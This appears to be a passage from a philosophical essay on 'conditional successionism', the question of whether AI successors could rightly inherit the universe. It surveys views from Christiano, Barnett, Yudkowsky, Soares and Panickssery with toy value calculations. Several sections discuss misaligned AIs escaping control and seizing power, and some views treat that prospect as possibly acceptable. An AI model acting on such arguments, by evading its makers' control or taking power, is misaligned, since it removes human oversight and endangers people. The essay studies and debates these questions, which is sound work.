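Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments that Barnett had mostly missed the point. He expected nearly all the value in the future to come from people or AIs trying to create value, and very little as a by-product of economic activity. A mind designed to have a wonderful life could contain far more value than one designed to run a warehouse, for the same amount of computing.

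The size of that difference matters a lot. Suppose an economy has 100 units of computing power and uses 99 of them for ordinary business, with each unit producing 1 point of value. Altruists use the remaining unit to create the best lives they can. If their unit produces 1,000 points, they create about ten times as much value as business does. If it produces only 10, business creates about ten times as much as they do.

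Greenblatt thinks the altruists might also control more than a tiny share. Suppose 10 per cent of people, weighted by wealth, want to do as much good as possible, and the other 90 per cent mainly compete for status. The status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or on the most impressive stars, and the altruists could then buy most of the computing power cheaply.

Barnett answered that an AI that gives itself an intensely happy life for selfish reasons creates just as much happiness as one that gives such a life to somebody else. That is true of a single life, but Greenblatt responded that selfish agents have no reason to make many more beings like themselves. About ten billion humans, however happy they made themselves, would create very little happiness compared with someone who deliberately filled galaxies with good lives. Barnett could say that unaligned AIs might be far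 more numerous than humans, but Greenblatt doubted that AIs trained by current methods would have preferences about their own experiences at all.

Farm animals are probably the best evidence about consciousness as a by-product of industry, and they support Greenblatt's view. Barnett himself notes that, apart from having children, people seem to create conscious beings most often to use them for something, such as meat. Farmers don't want the animals to suffer, but they often let it happen because preventing it costs money. A maximizer's workers would be in much the same position, and even less likely to get sympathy.

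Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, asked why people should expect unknown AIs to serve their values as well as humans would, when some humans are known to share those values. His toy model has a million possible sets of moral values. Humans hold some of them, including his, and AIs hold a random selection. Suppose humans and AIs each hold a thousand sets and give them equal weight. Humans are then certain to give his values a thousandth of the weight, while AIs have only a one in a thousand chance of holding his values and so give them a millionth on average.

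Barnett thought that AIs trained on human writing would be much less random than that, and might even be more utilitarian than people are. He assumed that companies would keep training their models to be helpful and kind even if all alignment researchers stopped work tomorrow. Shah replied that he might well agree if "unaligned" includes AIs trained that successfully, but that this amounts to saying alignment went fairly well. Much of their disagreement seems to be about what "unaligned" means. Barnett's case is reasonable for AIs that companies have shaped to resemble decent people, but weak for AIs that have ended up with strange goals.

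### How good would the AI's future have to be?

To apply Christiano's test with numbers, let extinction be worth 0 and a good human future be worth 1. The gamble with a 10 per cent risk of extinction is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so handing over to the AI is better only if its future has an expected value, V, above 0.9.

One simple way to estimate V uses three inputs:

- *c* is the probability that the AIs are conscious.
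- *w* is the probability that their lives are worthwhile, if they are conscious.
- *q* is how good the whole future would be if both are true, compared with a good human future.

If every other outcome is worth 0, then V = c × w × q. All the inputs in the table are made up for illustration.

| Case | c | w | q | V | Better than the gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably conscious, even odds of worthwhile lives | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | No |
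| Certainly conscious, same odds of worthwhile lives | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| Both almost certain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | Only just |
| Twice as good as a human future | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Happy paperclip maximizer that spends 1 per cent of its resources on minds | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

The value of c makes surprisingly little difference to V, even though most arguments about conscious AI are about c. In the first row, becoming certain that the AIs are conscious raises V only from 0.4 to 0.5. Neither c nor w can go above 1, so when q is 1, both have to be close to 1 before handing over makes sense. Changing q can change the answer completely, because q depends on what the AI does with its resources and could easily vary by a factor of a hundred. The happy maximizer has a c and w of 1, but its V is only 0.01 because it turns almost everything into wire. This assumes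 that value rises in proportion to the resources that go into good lives. Someone who thinks one small happy civilization is nearly as good as a galaxy of them would give the maximizer a much higher score.

The inputs also depend on the theory of welfare. If satisfying a being's preferences is good for it even if it feels nothing, c no longer matters. If a good life requires friendship and art, w is much lower for the maximizer.

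The calculation so far leaves out suffering. Suppose a future full of bad lives is as bad as a good human future is good, so that it scores -1. If c is 0.8 and w is 0.4, V is 0.8 × (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.16. If the AIs were certain to be conscious, V would fall to -0.2. Consciousness adds value only if the AIs' lives are good, so someone who expects them to suffer should hope they aren't conscious.

An unconscious maximizer might also score below 0. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that if valuable alien life could appear elsewhere, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed only us. The AI would turn planets into paperclips before that life could appear on them.

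Christiano chose the 10 per cent risk and doesn't defend it at length. For an extinction risk r, handing over is better if V is above 1 - r. The risk would have to exceed 60 per cent if V is 0.4, or 75 per cent if his guess of 25 per cent is taken as V. If the thing that might kill everyone is itself an AI, V has to be slightly higher, because extinction would then also lead to an AI future. If that future is worth 0.25, V has to exceed 0.925 at a 10 per cent risk.

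Barnett's argument mainly affects the value of the human future, which the example fixed at 1. He doubts that humans would create a paradise, at least by a utilitarian's standards, though he doesn't claim that unaligned AIs would either. Suppose that 1 stands for the best possible use of the universe, and that humans would achieve only 0.01 because they used nearly all their resources for their own comfort. The gamble is then worth 0.009. The maximizer with its 1 per cent of happy minds would be worth slightly more, 0.01, if those minds lived as well as any could. But if a tenth of humanity's resources went to people who deliberately created the best lives they could, the human future would be worth at least 0.1. The gamble would then be worth at least 0.09, nine times as much as the maximizer's future.

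## If a successor must meet human standards, is that just alignment?

Christiano and Barnett both judge an AI's future by values that people already hold. One reader of Christiano's 2018 post thought this meant he was talking about alignment. The reader suggested that anyone who would hand the universe to a simulated civilization rather than run a 10 per cent risk of extinction would do so because they hoped the civilization would be friendly. In that case, an unaligned AI is morally valuable only "when it is, in fact, aligned". The reader agreed that many people would be happy with a strange and wonderful AI civilization, but thought very few would want a boring one. The reader concluded that anyone who welcomes a successor must be assuming that its values match ours on some level.

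The charge applies to every conditional successionist, because they all want a successor that cares about the right things. If "the right things" just means the things humans care about, they seem to want what alignment researchers want.

### Doing what people want, and having good aims

Another reader replied that Christiano uses the word "alignment" more narrowly than this. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he calls an AI aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". His definition allows for honest mistakes. If you prefer oranges but your AI buys apples because it believes you like them, Christiano would still call it aligned. An AI that bought oranges only because of its own obsession with them would not be aligned, even though you wanted oranges.

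So an AI can be aligned without having good aims, or have good aims without being aligned:

- *Aligned, but with a worthless aim.* A billionaire sincerely wants the galaxy to be full of paperclips. His AI understands this perfectly, checks with him at every step and fills the galaxy with paperclips.
- *Misaligned, but with good aims.* A tobacco company builds an AI to sell cigarettes. Its training happens to leave it caring about the happiness of every conscious being and not at all about cigarettes. It slips out of the company's control and eventually founds something like the varied civilization among the test futures.

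A conditional successionist would reject the first AI and might welcome the second. The first AI would stop if the billionaire changed his mind, but that is almost its only advantage over the usual paperclip maximizer. An aligned AI could also waste most of the universe under a less eccentric owner. Barnett expects people to use aligned AI mainly for their own comfort, and has pointed to a chart showing that only about 3 per cent of American household spending in 2019 went to gifts and charity.

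The two kinds of AI also differ in who stays in control. Christiano notes that people who put an aligned AI in charge of the universe haven't really given up control, because it will keep doing what they want. If they put a good but unaligned successor in charge instead, they can't expect to get control back.

The first reader accepted the narrow definition but wasn't fully satisfied. The reader argued that we care whether the AI does what we actually value, and that whether it is *trying* to please us matters only as evidence of that.

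This better version of the charge is partly right, because people came up with all the standards that successionists propose. But a successor can meet a human standard without being much like a human. Dog show judges are people using criteria that people invented, but the winner is still a dog and doesn't care about the criteria. The reader similarly concedes that we can value another being's pleasure in things we would never enjoy ourselves.

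An important difference between the dog and an AI successor is that breeders who cared about the criteria spent many generations producing the dog. If nobody does the same for an AI, it is hard to see why the AI would have the qualities a successionist wants.

### Where a wonderful future would come from

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) opens with an imaginary critic who calls him provincial. The critic can easily picture a galaxy full of agents who are nothing like us and find great value in their own goals, and he would rather let the future go its own way than tie it to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". Yudkowsky replies that he would be delighted with such a galaxy, even if he could never understand its inhabitants' pleasures or life stories. But he thinks such a future is what people will get if things go right, and he expects a dull one if nobody passes on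 human morals in detail.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind could have nearly everything humans value and still ruin the future because one part is missing. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want the *feeling* of making discoveries and helping friends without caring whether it had done either, so it would give itself the feeling. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one value is essential in this way, but not that every value is.

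Many conditional successionists already agree with him about these cases. The first is much like the identical blissful minds, and the last is much like Erler's world of brilliant but unconscious AIs. But these successionists may dispute how likely such futures are.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people who welcome alien successors still rely on human values. They have given up the values that look obviously human, but still expect the successors to be conscious, enjoy themselves, learn and make choices. They don't notice this assumption because they never picture a future where it is false. The wish for a strange and wonderful universe is itself a value that some humans hold and a paperclip maximizer doesn't. In his view, valuable things appear because something that values them works to bring them about, so a worthwhile universe won't appear unless something that wants one survives.

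That last claim is slightly too strong, because evolution didn't value anything and still produced people. In the comments, Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that it only looks like a miracle because we judge the path that led to our values by those same values. That explains why we approve of the result, but it doesn't rule out something we would value arising again without anybody aiming at it. However, evolution took billions of years, and a superintelligence already using all the matter for paperclips wouldn't leave any for a second attempt.

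Nate Soares makes a similar case in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), mostly through two parables. In the first, humans travelling among the stars meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones say they would love to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they suggest trading instead. The humans are confused when they learn that the queen is sentient, because they expected all sentient life to respect other sentient life. The drones tell them that this respect is "a you thing".

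In the second, an engineer doubts that an AI will be obsessed with one thing. A colleague replies that humans would look just as obsessed to a squiggle maximizer, because we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never spare one for squiggles. The engineer then hopes that the AI's values will at least be complex, and they are. The AI burns every human for fuel, tears stars apart and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures dance and speak in ways that satisfy some drives the AI picked up in training. The shows are very complex, since no two speeches are alike. But nobody is watching them. The AI never had any feelings, and it took itself apart long ago because that was a more efficient way to make more shows.

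The puppets are a good addition to the paperclips because they pose a problem for a successionist whose only objection to paperclips is that they are all the same. Hanson said vast uniformity would disappoint him. The puppet shows aren't uniform, but it is hard to believe he would like them much better.

Soares distinguishes selfish human desires, like his own preference for vanilla ice cream, from inclusive ones, like wanting everyone, aliens included, to have whatever ice cream they enjoy. He says people often think he is demanding that AIs share his taste for vanilla, when he is asking that they have the inclusive desires. His critics assume AIs will pick these up automatically. But a desire can be *about* everyone without everyone having it, so we could care about the ant queen's welfare even if she didn't care about ours.

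Soares says he is mainly stating his position rather than arguing for it, and parables can't tell us what a real AI will want. In a reply, Christiano granted that the claim in the title is trivially true, but objected to the picture of an AI that cares so little about humans that it kills them all. Humans care about the preferences of other agents, and he thinks AIs might care a little too, although he still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. A little concern could make an enormous difference to people on Earth but much less to the rest of the universe, since the AI might leave us the solar system and fill everything else with puppets.

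### Standards that other minds might share

A conditional successionist can say that her standards merely happen to be ones humans hold. Similarly, humans are the only animals who know that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but that doesn't make this belief a human prejudice. She could mean that her standards are objectively correct, or that many kinds of mind would come to hold them whether or not they are correct.

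If the standards are objective, asking a successor to meet them is no more parochial than asking it to do arithmetic correctly. Objective standards would also make it easier to tell alignment from good aims. Humans might be badly wrong about morality, and an AI that did what we wanted would then be doing wrong. Bentham's Bulldog worries about this because nearly every past society has made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't. One possible mistake is ignoring the suffering of wild animals, who make up almost all sentient beings.

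But an AI would still have to discover the moral truth and care about it. Bentham's Bulldog would build AIs that are extremely good at philosophy and direct them to do whatever is objectively best. If the AIs found that nothing is, they would work out a compromise among reasonable human values. To test whether they are good enough, people could write philosophy benchmarks and ask professional philosophers whether the AIs outperform the best humans. So even a successionist who believes in moral truth needs human judges to decide which AIs to trust.

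The essay also considers people who don't much care what the moral truth is. An environmentalist might still want to save a forest after learning that something else matters more. The essay argues that she should change her mind, because a true moral claim describes what you *should* care about. That is fair if such truths exist, but it may not be very persuasive to someone who learns that the truth requires her species to die out.

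The claim about many kinds of mind doesn't need moral truth, but it does need facts about how minds come to exist. Yudkowsky gives it some support. He writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that if an alien species independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, we might even want to be friends. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, he rated how likely different minds are to have some human traits:

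| Trait | Aliens that evolved | A paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom that makes it want steady novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

These are only one person's guesses, but they suggest that a successionist who relies on widely shared values should say what process will produce the successor. Evolution among social creatures might fairly often produce someone we would like, which is the main attraction of Christiano's scheme for simulating a planet. It is less clear that a company training an AI to do its accounts would get the same result.

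One of Yudkowsky's critics takes this further and would study how minds that evolve together come to have curiosity, consciousness and affection, rather than list human values and try to put them into an AI. People could then try to keep the future within the conditions that produce these traits. This seems sensible, but someone would have to keep control of those conditions, possibly for a very long time.

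Another commenter doubted that human values are worth preserving in detail. The chess computer Deep Blue scored positions with a formula that had about 8,000 parts. An engineer could throw them all away and rebuild something just as good from the single aim of winning. On this view, human values are also just parts that serve some simpler purpose, and a successor could make its own. Someone replied that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, it would regard losing them as a disaster, however many games its replacement won. Most people love their friends for their own sake, so a successor that did well without friendship wouldn't console them.

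### People who would turn down a perfect successor

Some critics would reject a successor even if it passed every test in the earlier sections. Panickssery would because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she writes that people who work on AI safety would worry her greatly if she didn't think the risk of AI destroying humanity was low. She has the impression that many of them would rather have a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI replace humanity than have our actual descendants spread through space more slowly and achieve less "objective" value. So she doesn't treat alignment as a protection against succession. In the comments, she adds that an aligned AI can be a serious threat to anyone whose values differ enough from those of the people who aligned it.

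She accepts very gradual change to humanity, in which each generation comes from the last and endorses it, and no one is replaced at any point. Her example is our own evolution, which she describes as chimps slowly becoming humans. She contrasts this with chimps who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. A better species ends up in charge in both stories, but in the second the chimps have no descendants.

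She cares more about descent than about speed. If a computer simulated her family's future evolution very fast, without bugs and with every life in it as real as ours, she thinks that might be fine. She might even agree to edit her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, provided she could think seriously about each step. She is also setting a condition, but it concerns where the successor comes from. In principle, a long series of endorsed steps could end with a creature that wants only paperclips, though she presumably trusts that someone along the way would refuse to take the next step.

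One commenter objected that biology also gives people a desire to hurt those who oppose them, which the commenter works hard to suppress. If so, we can't decide whether to act on a preference just by calling it hardwired. Another thought this was a bad analogy, because people can prefer their own kind without sacrificing their other goals. The first disagreed, since a world with room only for humans might contain less joy and variety than one that also had sentient AIs. The same commenter could imagine AIs that people loved like grandchildren, but would want to meet them before accepting them as successors.

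Someone else proposed dividing the universe between "Mundane Mandy", who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and "Galaxy-brain Gavin", who cares equally about all minds. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest. If civilization can reach 10 billion light years, as another commenter estimated, Mandy would get only a thousandth of the space, because her sphere is a tenth as wide as the whole. One reply was that the trade still isn't fair, because Mandy doesn't want to risk everything she cares about for Gavin's small chance of a utopia. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar deal in which humans keep the solar system and some other resources.

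L Rudolf L defends people's holding on to what is theirs without relying on biology. He used the plastic forest to argue that people can't define what they love well enough to let someone replace it with more of the same. He proposes "a certain territoriality", in which people may protect their own part of the universe and have goals without justifying them in objective language. In his view, they and their descendants should be able to keep living and holding power even if somebody has "proved" that something else would be better.

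The reader who imagined a much better forest also pointed out that the ordinary one isn't as original as it looks. Loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on America's West Coast. Less than 1 per cent of the original forest survives in the East, where a fungus has almost wiped out the American chestnut. So the forest the walker loves probably replaced a grander one abruptly. If he regrets the logging, he should welcome an equally abrupt change that brought back the bigger trees and missing species.

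A second reader thought the forest successionist was "clearly correct" and couldn't work out what the other side believed. This reader felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of posthuman AIs. Somebody asked whether the reader would then toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot. The reader answered that today's robots aren't generally superior to babies. The reader also had no plans for children and preferred to spend the time on other things, including robots.

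These replies are convincing against anyone who thinks existing forests can't be improved. They are weaker against territoriality, because the walker can agree that a better forest is possible and still refuse to let a stranger replace his.

The reader with the better forest had a stronger objection to that refusal. If everyone may pursue their goals without justifying them, an AI could claim the whole reachable universe as its territory. The founders of AI companies could also use the principle to keep building such an AI. A ban on aggression might not help, because humans could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights. The reader concludes that the principle amounts to "might makes right" and protects humans only while they hold the power.

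L Rudolf L could answer that an AI ought to respect other people's territory as well as its own. That seems right, but it is a moral rule that applies to everyone, and he can't defend it just by saying that we happen to have it. The rule also protects people only if the AI cares about it. Someone who wants humans to keep the future therefore needs to get certain values into AIs just as much as someone who wants to give it away.

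### Could an AI be one of us?

If Panickssery prefers her own kind, it matters who belongs to that kind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks who "we" are when philosophers warn that AI may destroy us, and the answer depends on what sort of thing a person is.

According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, so a non-biological AI can't be one of us, even if "us" includes species that evolve from ours. On this view, we would be extinct if AIs replaced all these organisms.

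According to psychological theories, we are minds. People who hold this view often appeal to brain transplants. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, you would wake up in the new body. On some versions, minds like ours need biological brains, which would exclude ordinary computers. On others, a mind like ours could be made of anything, as long as it had the right mental states with the right connections between them. Superintelligent AIs might then count as some of us, perhaps as our "exceptionally gifted brethren". If they outlived everyone else, we wouldn't strictly have gone extinct, though it could still be a catastrophe if they had killed the rest of us.

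Sauchelli doubts that today's AIs qualify, because he isn't convinced that a digital system can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are. He thinks AIs might deserve moral concern anyway, as some animals do. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns proposes including human bodies in the definition of humanity, because it may matter to us that human bodies are the ones achieving things. Sauchelli rejects this proposal. He also thinks kinship can guide policy only if there is a strong enough reason for it to matter. Panickssery would probably say she doesn't need a further reason to prefer her family.

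Even if some AIs are "us", they might be terrible successors, just as plenty of people have relatives they wouldn't trust with power. A conscious paperclip maximizer with lasting memories and long-term plans might pass a loose psychological test for being one of us, even though its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

### What a condition means for a misaligned takeover

A conditional successionist, unlike an unconditional one, has reason to worry about what a misaligned AI would do with the universe. Before she can be relaxed about an AI escaping its makers' control, she has to ask how likely the AI is to meet her standard.

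Barnett considers the paperclip maximizer a misleading image of unaligned AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he cites his own Twitter poll as evidence that the image shapes opinion among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. If training on human writing gives most AIs fairly human concerns, the chance of meeting human standards could be quite high for misaligned AIs in general.

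However, the AIs that take over won't be typical of misaligned AIs, because those with good aims would be less willing to do it. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that companies might build any of 100 misaligned AIs, all strong enough to take over, and that 20 of them meet her standard. Half of the other 80 would seize power, but only 2 of the 20 good ones would, perhaps to prevent some atrocity. The share that meets her standard then falls from 20 per cent of all the misaligned AIs to less than 5 per cent of the 42 that would take over. It should fall for any standard that includes concern for others. It needn't fall if she requires only consciousness, because a ruthless AI can be conscious too.

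Alexander reaches a similar conclusion at Astral Codex Ten, where he says the kind of AI he would be comfortable ceding the future to "won't appear by default". He thinks making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust with the fate of humanity. He wants people to do that work instead of blithely assuming they will get an AI they like.

The charge about alignment comes closest to being right here. Good aims and alignment are different, but anyone who wants an AI with good aims has to be able to choose its aims and check that the choice worked. Alignment researchers are trying to learn how to do both. If engineers can't reliably make an AI want to follow instructions, they probably can't make it kind, curious and fond of music either.

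Bentham's Bulldog is keener on a handoff than Alexander, but would set strict conditions. People would need strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden motives, either from their behaviour when they had real chances to misbehave or from inspecting their internal workings. The AIs should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and should first prove themselves in smaller roles, such as running a company. Handing the world to a misaligned AI would be "extremely bad", and people should do it only if the alternative is worse. Bentham's Bulldog supports regulating who may build very powerful AIs, and suggests an international project as one way to stop a company or government from using them to grab power. Bentham's Bulldog is more wary of short-term measures to prevent a handoff, because these could make one less likely ever to happen.

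Faggella wants international coordination on AI instead of a race between companies. He also hosts interviews about governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, including an episode of The Trajectory with Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology called "Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination". In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), he discusses whether humanity should *eventually* create AGI, which is a different question from whether to create it soon.

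Patience makes sense for someone with his standard. If a worthy successor could flourish for a billion years, waiting 50 years would use up about 0.000005 per cent of that time. If the wait made a worthy successor just one percentage point more likely, and an unworthy one would be worth nothing, the expected gain would be about 200,000 times the loss. This calculation ignores any dangers the delay might bring, such as a nuclear war.

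Conditional successionists could still do harm if people take up their enthusiasm for succession without their conditions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that an ideology that favours letting AIs set humanity's goals may soon gain traction. A company in a hurry could easily adopt the idea that its AI is humanity's heir without checking whether the AI is conscious or cares about anyone.

Panickssery agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. She and a conditional successionist might therefore support the same project in an emergency. They would disagree if humanity were safe and someone offered them a successor that really was better, because Panickssery would still refuse it.
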